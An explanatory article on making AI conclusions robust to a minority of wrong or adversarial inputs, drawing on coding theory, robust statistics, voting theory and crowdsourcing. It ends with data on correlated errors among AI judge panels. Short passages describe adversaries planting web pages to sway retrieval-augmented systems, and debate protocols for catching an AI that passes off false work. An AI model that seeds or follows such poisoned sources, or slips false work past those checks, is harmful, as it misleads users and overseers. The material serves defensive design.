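# Designing AI tasks so that answers survive a minority of corrupted inputs

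## What does it mean for an answer to survive wrong inputs?

Many AI systems reach conclusions by consulting outside sources such as web pages, database entries, other models and human judgments, any of which can be wrong. A task is robust to corrupted inputs if a limited share of them can be wrong, in any way, and the conclusion is still the same as if all of them had been right. Communications engineers have worked on this problem since Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming founded coding theory around 1950, and statisticians have worked on it since Peter Huber's 1964 work on contaminated data. Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems took it up in earnest in 2025 and 2026, and they borrow from both fields.

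### The parts of a task

A system puts questions to one or more sources, such as people, documents, websites or other models. Each answer is an input. An aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average, combines the inputs into one conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. An AI agent doing social science claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone involved agrees to believe the claim if a majority of correct, published papers support it. Each input is whether a paper is correct and whether it supports the claim, and the aggregation rule is the vote over papers.

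Theorists call a source an oracle when a system can ask it questions but cannot inspect how it arrives at the answers. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) treats database queries, calls to specialised services and requests for human judgment all as oracle queries. This abstraction leaves out a lot, including why a source is wrong, but it keeps the number of wrong answers, and most of the theory uses little else.

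One leading case is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. A retriever searches a collection for the passages that best match the question, either by shared words or by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The model then writes its answer using those passages. The method dates from 2020 and lets a model use recent or specialised facts without retraining. The passages are the inputs, and the model aggregates them, usually without a stated rule, so it is hard to work out how many bad passages would change the answer.

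Passages sometimes contradict each other. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) sampled 700 facts from the English Wikipedia and confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3%, contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. The true share is probably higher, since their search tool can miss contradictions. They also found that in FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems, the verdict on 7.3% of the claims marked as supported depended on which Wikipedia article served as evidence. Not every disagreement is an error, though. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) separate misinformation and noise from ambiguity, where two pages differ because they concern different things with the same name and both are right.

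Human labelling is the other leading case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the chatbot to score well on those predictions. When several annotators judge the same item, the majority label usually stands, but it can be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that dropping the annotators whose answers were least consistent flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Labels also serve as answer keys, which can be wrong too. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-examines two datasets that test whether models can translate English into formal logic, and reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items in each. Correcting the errors raised the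 measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

### How inputs go wrong

The mildest errors are random and independent, like a tired labeller's misclicks. Each answer has some probability of being wrong, regardless of whether the others are. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models its oracle this way, with independent responses even to a repeated question. A system can then remove most of the noise by repeating the question enough times and taking the majority answer, provided each answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

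A systematic error does not average out, because the source repeats it every time. A labeller who misunderstands the instructions, for example, will keep misapplying them. A post on human error in AI oversight by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that if people are systematically wrong about a question, the system has to find different questions that avoid the mistake. Several sources can also share one systematic error, as when ten websites copy the same faulty encyclopedia entry.

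The worst case is an adversary who knows the task. Robust statistics defines this case precisely in what *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) calls the strong contamination model. The adversary may inspect all n data points and replace up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The error fraction ε (epsilon) is the largest share of inputs that the analysis assumes to be corrupted. For a RAG system, the adversary is someone who plants web pages knowing which queries the system will make and how it will weigh the responses.

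Under a guarantee against this adversary, the conclusion stands no matter which inputs change, up to a share ε, and no matter what they change to. This covers accidental errors, such as misclicks or a shared misunderstanding, as well as deliberate ones, so a designer need not know which to expect. The guarantee holds only if the corrupted share is no more than ε. Of the errors that occur without an attacker, systematic ones are the most likely to exceed that limit, because one popular misconception can corrupt most of the inputs at once.

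If each of n inputs is wrong at random with probability ε, then εn is only the expected number of errors, a point that *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) makes about Huber's older model of contamination. Suppose a task has 1,000 inputs and tolerates 100 wrong ones. At an error rate of 10%, more than 100 inputs are wrong nearly half the time. At 8%, this happens about one time in a hundred, and with 10,000 inputs and a tolerance of 1,000 it practically never does. Rudra gives the general argument in *Algorithmic Coding Theory*. A method that corrects any pattern of errors up to a fraction p also handles random errors at any rate slightly below p, and its chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the message gets longer. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) similarly treats random contamination at rate ε as adversarial contamination with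 a slightly larger fraction. A margin like this gives less protection when there are few inputs. With ten inputs, each wrong with probability 20%, three or more are wrong about a third of the time.

Guaranteeing recovery from worst-case errors also means tolerating fewer errors. For messages written in a large alphabet, the difference is a factor of two (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, 2013, *Bridging the Gap Between Shannon and Hamming*). If half of the transmitted symbols are redundancy, the receiver can recover from worst-case errors in up to a quarter of the symbols, but from random errors in nearly half. Someone who can justify assuming that errors are independent therefore needs less redundancy than someone guarding against an adversary. It is hard to see who could justify that assumption for web pages, which anybody can write or copy.

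### The definition of ε-robust

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, wanted to check an AI system's work by looking at only a few of its answers, and for that they needed to know when a few wrong answers could not matter. Their definition is simplest when the questions are fixed in advance. (If later questions depend on earlier answers, one error can change what the system asks next, and the counting gets more delicate.) Let C be the task, x the problem it has to solve, and y the list of correct answers to the ℓ questions that C asks about x. Write C(x; y) for the resulting conclusion. Then C is ε-robust if

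C(x; y′) = C(x; y) for every x, and for every list y′ that differs from y in at most εℓ places.

Semnani and colleagues found conflicting dates on Wikipedia for the creation of the duchy of Châtellerault. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy in 1515, but a table elsewhere in the encyclopedia says the title was created in 1492. Suppose a system looks up the year on ten pages and accepts an answer only if a strict majority, at least six pages, give it. Eight pages give 1515 and two give 1492. If an adversary can alter some of the eight, its best strategy is to change every page it alters to 1492.

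| Pages altered | Pages with 1515 | Pages with 1492 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 1515 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 1515 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1515 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | none (tie) |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1492 |

The answer stays the same if any two pages change, so on this question the vote tolerates an error fraction of 0.2 but not 0.3. Its margin, the number of inputs that would have to change to alter the conclusion, is three. The same reasoning helps a reader who sees only the eight-to-two result and doesn't know which pages are accurate. If at most two of the ten are corrupted, correcting them would leave at least six pages with 1515, so ten accurate pages would have given the same answer.

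Altering three pages is enough to destroy the conclusion, but an adversary who wants the system to report 1492 has to alter four. Goldwasser and Kalai's version of the definition counts only the second kind of damage, where the system accepts a false claim. A computation is ε-robust on a particular x if the claim is true, or if accepting it would take wrong answers to at least an ε-fraction of the questions. The false claim "most of these pages give 1492" needs four wrong answers out of ten, so ε is 0.4. The definition doesn't protect a true claim from being rejected, which is reasonable when the worry is an AI system that passes off false work as correct.

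Li and colleagues also attach the condition to one x at a time, whereas Chen and colleagues require it for every x. The difference matters a lot for votes, because the robustness of a majority vote depends on how the correct answers are split. In Li and colleagues' example, if only 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a single misjudged paper overturns the result, while a two-thirds majority can withstand many such errors. They measure this with fractional block sensitivity, which is high for the close vote and low for the lopsided one. Under Chen and colleagues' stricter definition, one problem with a 50-to-49 split disqualifies the whole task, even if every other problem has a large majority.

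### Which minority?

"A minority of the inputs is wrong" can mean that a minority of the sources is wrong on each question, or that the answers to a minority of the questions are wrong. The difference shows up in checking a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right, a task Chen and colleagues use as motivation. Say five lawyers read each of the contract's 100 clauses, which makes 500 inputs. The majority decides whether each clause is sound, and the contract passes only if all 100 clauses are.

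Suppose two of the five lawyers are wrong about every clause. Then 200 of the 500 inputs are wrong, or 40%, but the verdict on the contract is still correct because the other three lawyers outvote them on each clause. Now suppose the only errors are on one liability clause, where three of the five lawyers overlook a flaw. Then only three of the 500 inputs are wrong, or 0.6%, but a bad contract passes.

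Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, either by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote protects against a few wrong sources on each question, but not against a question that most sources get wrong. For the final answer to survive wrong verdicts on some questions, the rule that combines the verdicts must tolerate them. For example, the rule could pass any contract with at least 95 sound clauses, but few clients would want that, so here robustness conflicts with the purpose of the task.

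UK AISI's post assumes that human judges are wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions and that nobody knows which ones. It notes that this fraction depends on which questions are counted, because people may be right about nearly all the questions they ordinarily meet but wrong about most of the odd ones that a particular system puts to them. For a task with a fixed list of questions, the relevant fraction is the share of that list that the judges get wrong.

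### Robust and still wrong

A robust aggregation rule gives the answer it would have given if all its inputs were correct, but that answer can still be wrong. A rule that answers "1515" to every question is perfectly robust, because no input can change its answer, but it is useless. Li and colleagues therefore also require the rule to return the right answer whenever all the inputs are right. Their majority vote of published papers could fail this requirement. If journals seldom print studies that find against an assumption, most published papers may support it even though it is false and every paper is sound.

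In the formal definition, a correct answer is whatever the oracle returns. If the oracle is the web as it stands, a system that faithfully copies a false date from a page has received a correct answer. To apply the definition to false pages, the oracle must stand for what an accurate page would have contained. This causes no problem for dates, but it can for human judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators have no settled opinion about what they are rating and answer only because the form requires it. In that case, there is no correct input for the conclusion to match.

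## How many errors can a yes-or-no conclusion tolerate?

How many wrong inputs a conclusion can tolerate depends on how the inputs are split between yes and no and on the rule for combining them. Suppose a system asks 99 yes-or-no questions and combines the answers into a single yes or no. Under a majority rule, the conclusion is yes if at least 50 answers are yes. Under AND, it is yes only if all 99 are, as with a contract that passes only if every clause is sound. Under OR, one yes is enough, as when a drug gets a warning label if any trial found a serious side effect. Under parity, the conclusion is yes if the number of yeses is odd. Parity is the right rule when each yes reverses the result so far. For example, a system might work out whether a policy is in force by asking, for each of 99 days, whether officials changed its status that day.

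The table gives the margin in four situations, that is, the smallest number of answers that would have to change to flip the conclusion.

| Rule | 99 yes | 66 yes | 50 yes | 0 yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50 | 17 | 1 | 50 |
| AND | 1 | 33 | 49 | 99 |
| OR | 99 | 66 | 50 | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under AND, a single error can overturn a yes, but a no is overturned only if every failure behind it is missed. If 20 clauses of a contract are bad, the contract passes only if the lawyers miss all 20. Under OR, one false report can turn a no into a yes, but a yes based on 50 reports stands unless all 50 are wrong. Under parity, one error always flips the conclusion, however much evidence there is.

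### Every rule has a weak spot

If two lists of inputs lead to opposite conclusions, we can turn the first into the second by changing one input at a time. The conclusion must change at some step, and the lists just before and after that step differ in only one input. Any rule that can give both answers therefore has lists on which a single error changes the conclusion. Only a constant rule, like the one that always answers "1515", is robust on every possible list.

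This argument does not refute the definition by Chen and colleagues, because their definition covers only lists of correct answers and lists close to them, and some lists may never occur as correct answers. If correct answers always produce lopsided votes, a 50-to-49 split can arise only through many errors. How lopsided the votes must be depends on how many errors the rule tolerates. If a fixed rule tolerates t errors around one list that gives yes and around another that gives no, the two lists must differ in at least 2t + 1 places. If they differed in 2t or fewer, some list halfway between them would be within t changes of both, and the rule would have to give both yes and no for that list.

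### Most lists can be close to the boundary

When every list is equally likely, as if each input were a fair coin flip, the fragile lists are not so rare that a well-designed rule could ignore them. This follows from a theorem that Harper proved in 1966, which Räty (2018) states exactly in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem*. The neighbourhood of a set A of yes-or-no lists of length n is all the lists within t changes of some member of A. Among sets of a given size, the neighbourhood is smallest when A contains the lists with the fewest yeses. Such a set contains every list with at most r yeses and, if more are needed to reach the given size, a particular selection of those with r + 1.

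The bound implies that, for any balanced rule on 9,999 inputs (one that gives yes for exactly half of all possible lists), an adversary who sees all the inputs can flip the conclusion on at least 95% of lists by changing at most 100 inputs, or about 1%. Majority voting attains the bound exactly, so no balanced rule does better by this measure. The number of changes needed grows only like √n, where n is the number of inputs, so with a million inputs about 1,000 changes, or 0.1%, flip the result equally often.

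Making one conclusion rare does not help much. *Metric embeddings of cubes into dense subsets of cubes* derives a corollary of Harper's theorem: if at least a share e^(−ε²n/2) of all lists lead to a conclusion, then all but a share e^(−ε²n/2) of lists are within εn changes of one that does. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.03, that share is about 1.1%, so even if a rule gives yes on only that share of lists, nearly 99% of lists are within 300 changes of a yes.

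The corollary holds for any rule. *Metric embeddings of cubes into dense subsets of cubes* (2026) applies it to a problem in pure geometry.

Harper's adversary reads every input before choosing which ones to alter. An attacker who already controls certain websites or voters, and can corrupt only those, has less freedom. Ben-Or and Linial (1985) studied this weaker attacker in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*. In their model, everyone outside a fixed coalition votes by tossing a fair coin, and the coalition sees the tosses before voting as it likes. Majority voting does badly here too. Filmus (2025) shows in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* that bribing a constant multiple of √n people in advance is enough to bias the result. With 9,999 voters, a coalition of 200 gets the result it wants about 98% of the time.

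Ben-Or and Linial found voting schemes that resist coalitions much better than majority does. Kahn, Kalai and Linial later proved a limit on all such schemes in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*. An input's influence is the probability that its value decides the conclusion when the other inputs are fair coin flips. Every balanced rule on n inputs has an input with influence of at least a constant times log n / n. Corrupting the most influential input, then the most influential of those left, and so on, pushes the conclusion steadily in one direction. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) state in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* that, as a result, for either conclusion and any fixed failure probability, some coalition of order n / log n inputs can force the conclusion with at most that chance of failing. Ajtai and Linial proved that some nearly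 balanced rules resist every coalition up to order n / (log n)². Nobody has closed the gap between the two bounds.

A rule that gives each voter little influence can still be vulnerable to coalitions. Filmus describes a rule called Tribes, which divides the voters into small groups and outputs yes if any group votes yes unanimously. With 10,000 voters, any one group of about ten can force a yes, even though each voter has roughly a tenth of the influence they would have under majority vote.

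These theorems concern yes-or-no inputs, while a web page can contain almost anything. With richer inputs, a small coalition may only be able to force one of the conclusions. Suppose each of n reviewers has a 1-in-n chance of raising an objection, and a proposal passes only if nobody objects. One corrupt reviewer can block the proposal, but a small coalition cannot ensure that it passes, because the honest reviewers may still object. Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that a small coalition can always force at least one conclusion. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this in September 2026, with a coalition of order n / √(log n). Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, then reduced the size to order n / log n, using a proof that ChatGPT-6 Astra found after he gave it two brief suggestions.

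All these limits assume independent inputs, and they matter only when both conclusions are reasonably likely. Talagrand's *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* proves that, for n independent inputs of any kind, if a conclusion has probability p, the probability that reaching it takes k or more changes is at most e^(−k²/4n) / p. This bound is useless when p is tiny. For example, if each of 99 papers independently has an 80% chance of supporting a claim, about 79 will support it, so typically about 30 would have to change to reverse the majority. A majority against the claim is so improbable that the theorem puts no useful limit on this margin. Even a simple vote has a large margin when the evidence leans strongly one way, but a clever rule cannot make up for evidence that is close to a coin toss. Copied pages can also produce a large margin, whether or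 not their source is right.

### Certificates for votes

The tally of a vote determines how many errors the result can tolerate. The lead is the winner's votes minus the runner-up's. An adversary who alters one vote can at most move it from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so the winner is safe against k′ alterations if the lead exceeds 2k′. An added vote can cut the lead by at most one, so the winner is safe against k′ added votes if its lead among the untouched votes exceeds k′. Deleting one of the winner's votes also cuts the lead by one.

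Both guarantees are certificates, meaning proofs about one particular case, and they can also be used to infer the original winner from the final tally. If at most k′ votes were altered, a lead of more than 2k′ proves that the same side won before the changes. If up to k′ fake votes were added to the genuine ones, a lead of more than k′ is enough.

The eight-to-two vote on the duchy of Châtellerault has a lead of six, so it withstands five added pages but only two altered ones. Which limit applies depends on how the system collects pages. A planted page is an addition if the system reads everything it finds. If the system reads only the top ten results, the planted page may push out a genuine one, which counts as an alteration.

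With only two options, the winner needs more than 1/2 + ε of the votes to survive the alteration of a share ε of them. That means more than 60% support if 10% of the votes may be altered, and more than 70% if 20% may be. With three or more options, only the lead over the runner-up matters. If five pages give 1515, three give 1492 and two give 1514, changing one page from 1515 to 1492 produces a four-to-four tie, even though 1515 had half the votes.

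### Fractional block sensitivity

An inspector can't tell from the margin where to look for errors, and in a close vote they could be almost anywhere. Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how hard the errors can be to find. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits the measure to a 2013 paper by Tal.

Fix a rule and a list of yes-or-no inputs. A sensitive block B is a set of inputs that flips the conclusion if all of its members change at once. Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that share no inputs. The fractional version allows blocks to overlap and gives each a weight w_B, provided that the blocks containing any one input have a total weight of at most 1. The largest achievable total is ρ:

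ρ = max Σ_B w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B, and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every input i.

This is a linear program, so it has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. The dual puts weights t_i on the inputs instead, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1:

ρ = min Σ_i t_i, subject to t_i ≥ 0 for every input i, and Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

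The dual solution works as an inspection plan. Suppose errors have flipped the conclusion and an inspector can check one input. An inspector who picks input i with probability t_i / ρ finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ, whichever inputs are wrong. The first program gives the adversary's best reply, which is to corrupt block B with probability w_B / ρ. Each input is then corrupted with probability at most 1/ρ, so no inspector can do better than 1/ρ. Li and colleagues use the inspector's probabilities to choose which part of an AI system's argument to examine in a debate.

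In the earlier example, 66 of the 99 papers are in favour. Every sensitive block must contain at least 17 of those 66, because reversing fewer would leave a majority in favour. Giving each supporting paper a weight of 1/17, and the rest zero, satisfies the dual with a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading equal weight over all possible groups of 17 supporting papers gives the same total in the first program, so 66/17 is optimal. Li and colleagues give the value as 4, the ratio of the two thirds of inputs in favour to the one sixth that must change, which is exact when the number of papers is large. Ordinary block sensitivity here is only 3, because 66 papers contain at most three non-overlapping groups of 17.

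With 50 of 99 papers in favour, each supporting paper is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ is 50. For AND over n true inputs, changing any one input flips the conclusion, so ρ is n. An inspector with one check therefore has about a 26% chance of finding an error in the two-thirds vote, 2% in the close vote and 1% in an AND over 99 inputs.

A low ρ does not always mean a large margin. Suppose 98 clauses of a contract are sound and one is bad, so the AND rule rejects it. Changing that one verdict would flip the conclusion, so the margin is 1. But ρ is also 1, the lowest possible value for a rule that can give both answers, because an inspector knows exactly which verdict to check. A large margin does guarantee a low ρ. Li and colleagues point out that if a conclusion tolerates errors in any share ε of its inputs, then ρ is at most 1/ε, because equal weights on all the inputs satisfy the dual.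 A low ρ may be enough for a system that can check its inputs, but a system that can't check them needs a large margin.

### Leaving close questions undecided

A system can return "undecided" unless the lead exceeds 2k′, where k′ is the number of altered votes it is designed to tolerate. If the adversary alters at most k′ votes, every definite answer matches the result of the unaltered vote. The path argument still applies, but a path from yes to no now passes through "undecided", and turning one definite answer into the opposite takes at least 2k′ + 1 alterations.

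The adversary can still prevent an answer. An answer is guaranteed only if the unaltered vote has a lead of more than 4k′, because the adversary can reduce the lead by 2k′ and the system answers only when the remaining lead is more than 2k′. With 99 papers and k′ = 5, the system answers when it counts at least 55 papers on one side, but an answer is guaranteed only when the true count is at least 60.

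Caution leaves some questions undecided even without an attack. The next table gives the share that would be left undecided if each of 99 inputs were independently a yes with the stated probability.

| Altered votes guarded against (k′) | 50% yes | 60% yes | 80% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 69% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 51% | under 0.1% |

Protecting against corrupted inputs leaves few questions unanswered when the evidence is lopsided, but nearly all of them when it is evenly split. These contested questions may be the ones on which a user most wants help. Li and colleagues set a stricter rule in their debate protocol, where an AI system loses outright if its argument's ρ exceeds a preset cap.

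If a system abstains whenever a single error could change its answer, it can never return a yes for AND, because the margin is 1 even when every input is true. It can reject a contract with several bad clauses, but it has to abstain on a contract with none. Under parity the margin is always 1, so the same system would abstain on every question.

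## When does asking several people or models and taking the majority help?

Asking more people or models helps if it makes a wrong majority less likely, and that depends on how accurate they are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the most favourable case for majority voting in 1785. In this case, each juror answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority of an odd-sized jury becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If p is below one half, the majority of a large jury is almost certain to be wrong.

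*Odds Law* (2026) quantifies this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value. The majority of n jurors is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

For 11 judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, the bound on the majority's error rate is 13.8%. This is loose, since the exact probability that six or more of them are wrong is about 1.2%, but the bound still shows that less accurate judges are needed in much larger numbers. Using the bound to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% requires 27 judges who are right 80% of the time, or more than 900 who are right 55% of the time.

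Now suppose the 11 judges are all wrong on the same 20% of questions. Every vote is unanimous, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time, just as a single judge would be.

Judges can make the same errors without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes such as a misleading witness, a shared method or a noisy room. Suppose jurors are right 90% of the time on seven questions out of eight, but only 10% of the time on the eighth, where a witness lies convincingly. Each juror is right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of 11 jurors is wrong on about 12.5% of questions, almost all of them ones where the witness lies, and adding jurors doesn't help.

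### The effective number of judges

Most real panels fall between full independence and identical errors. The usual measure is the pairwise correlation r between judges' errors, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. The share of judges who are wrong varies from question to question, and for n judges it varies as much as it would for

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With r = 0.3, eleven judges count as 11/4, or 2.75. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, a limit that *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) also derives, so no number of judges with r = 0.3 counts as more than 3.3.

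The formula describes only the variance of the vote share, and many patterns of error have the same variance. The majority of these 11 judges can therefore have a different error rate from the majority of three independent judges, which is wrong 10.4% of the time. In every row of the next table, each of the 11 judges is wrong 20% of the time and every pair has r = 0.3.

| How the errors fall | Majority wrong |
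|---|---|
| A random five judges are wrong on 41% of questions, and all 11 on 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All judges vote alike on 30% of questions and independently on the rest | 6.8% |
| Questions vary smoothly in difficulty (a beta distribution) | 13.6% |
| A random six judges are wrong on 32% of questions, and one on 26% | 32% |

The top and bottom rows show the extremes possible with these accuracies and correlations. In the bottom row, voting is worse than asking a single judge. The second row uses a model from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026). *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives a general upper bound that is 39% here, so accuracy and correlation together do limit how often the majority can be wrong. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a bare majority of jurors is right on every question, so the vote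 never fails however large the jury. A low effective number is a reason to distrust a panel's apparent agreement, but finding out how often its majority is wrong requires testing the panel on questions with known answers.

### Estimating who is reliable

If some workers are better than others, a vote that counts them equally wastes information. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each worker's reliability without an answer key, for cases where several clinicians classify the same patients. It works as follows:

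1. Guess every answer, for example by taking the majority label.
2. Estimate each worker's error rates by comparing the worker's labels with the current guesses.
3. Recompute how likely each answer is, giving more weight to workers with low estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the estimates settle.

When two answers are equally likely beforehand, a worker who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a worker who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two who are right 60% of the time say no. The first worker's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes, and each of the others gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for no. Combined, these odds make yes four times as likely as no, even though most of the workers said no.

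Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, point out that this procedure can depend heavily on the initial guesses and had no performance guarantee. They designed a related method with a guarantee. It assigns questions to workers at random, then alternates between weighting answers by each worker's apparent reliability and re-estimating that reliability from the worker's answers to other questions.

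They measure a crowd's quality by q, the average of (2p − 1)² over workers, where p is a worker's probability of answering correctly. It is 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. To reach an error rate of δ, their method needs on the order of (1/q) log(1/δ) labels per question, and no method can beat this by more than a constant factor for every crowd of quality q. Majority voting can need on the order of 1/q² labels per question.

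The difference is large in a crowd where 10% of workers are always right and the rest flip coins (q = 0.1). Someone who knew which workers were which could be wrong only when every label on a question came from a coin-flipper, and then only half the time. They would need 38 labels per question to get below a 1% error rate. A majority vote needs about 540, because a label from a random worker is right only 55% of the time.

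This benefit requires each worker to answer enough questions to reveal their reliability. Karger and colleagues tried the method on 50 colour comparisons answered by 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It started to beat majority voting at about eight labels per question. The guarantee also assumes that a worker is equally likely to err on every question, independently of the others. If one question misleads nearly everyone, the method can count their shared error as evidence of reliability.

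### When most workers are unreliable

Workers may also collude, as when firms buy good reviews for themselves and bad ones for their rivals. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) assumes that only a fraction α of raters is reliable, possibly well under half. The rest can coordinate, and they know how the reliable raters behave. A manager wants to pick out the best items and can rate a few personally.

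The manager's own ratings are essential. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, the other four fifths can form four groups of the same size, each agreeing on its own false ranking. The manager cannot tell from the raters' answers alone which of the five groups is honest. But if a fraction α of the raters are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so the manager can rate a few items personally and keep the group whose ratings match best.

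Finding the groups is harder, because each rater sees only a few items and two raters seldom see the same one. Steinhardt and colleagues treat the ratings as a large table with most entries missing. Reliable raters roughly agree, so their rows should be nearly identical, and an optimisation that favours tables with few distinct patterns can fill the gaps. The optimisation also limits how many items each rater can mark as good, so a spammer can't gain influence by praising everything.

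To select the best fraction β of items, with average quality within δ of the true best, the manager needs about 1/(βδ²) ratings and each worker about 1/(βα³δ⁴), ignoring constants and logarithms. If there are as many items as workers, neither number grows with the size of the crowd, but both can still be large. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formulas give 1,000 ratings for the manager and 12.5 million for each worker. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number for workers can probably be reduced. The reliable workers must also make independent errors and rank items roughly as the manager does, so the method does not correct a bias that they all share with the manager.

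### When the majority is wrong

Sometimes most people are wrong because the right answer depends on something few of them know. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because both sides were about equally confident.

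In the "surprisingly popular" method, each person answers a question and predicts how others will vote. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. When people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who answered yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who correctly answered no expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for yes was therefore higher than the actual vote for yes, so the method selected no.

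To see why this can work, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know both figures but not which case is true, so their predictions of the yes vote average somewhere between 60% and 90%. If 60% actually vote yes, that is less than predicted, which shows that the correct answer is no. A majority vote would return yes in both cases.

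The proof assumes many respondents who reason correctly from their evidence and know how common each answer would be in each situation. The method worked reasonably well with real people, who meet these conditions only roughly. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted fairly even splits. Prelec and colleagues warn that the method can't make up for misleading evidence, and that respondents can manipulate it by lying about their predictions. With ten respondents, one person who changes a prediction from 80% to 0% lowers the average prediction by eight percentage points.

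### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Panels of AI judges are now common, but models from different companies may catch fewer of each other's errors than developers often assume. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

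Some of this overlap could arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this explanation with nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that had each been labelled by 100 people. Kohli then simulated judges that had the same error rates at each level of difficulty but made their errors independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, although Kohli measured difficulty by how much humans disagreed, which may be a poor guide to what models find hard.

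In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer models which of two responses was better. Their panel of three frontier models was GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and they also tested three Gemini models, for six frontier judges in total. The table compares panels from the two studies, and its last three rows use the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | r | Effective number | Average member's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
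|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72.0% |
| Five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote, so the frontier panel gained little from voting. The mixed panel had a much higher effective number of independent judges but was slightly less accurate, because its weaker members also voted. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, however, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against the frontier panel's 68.0%.

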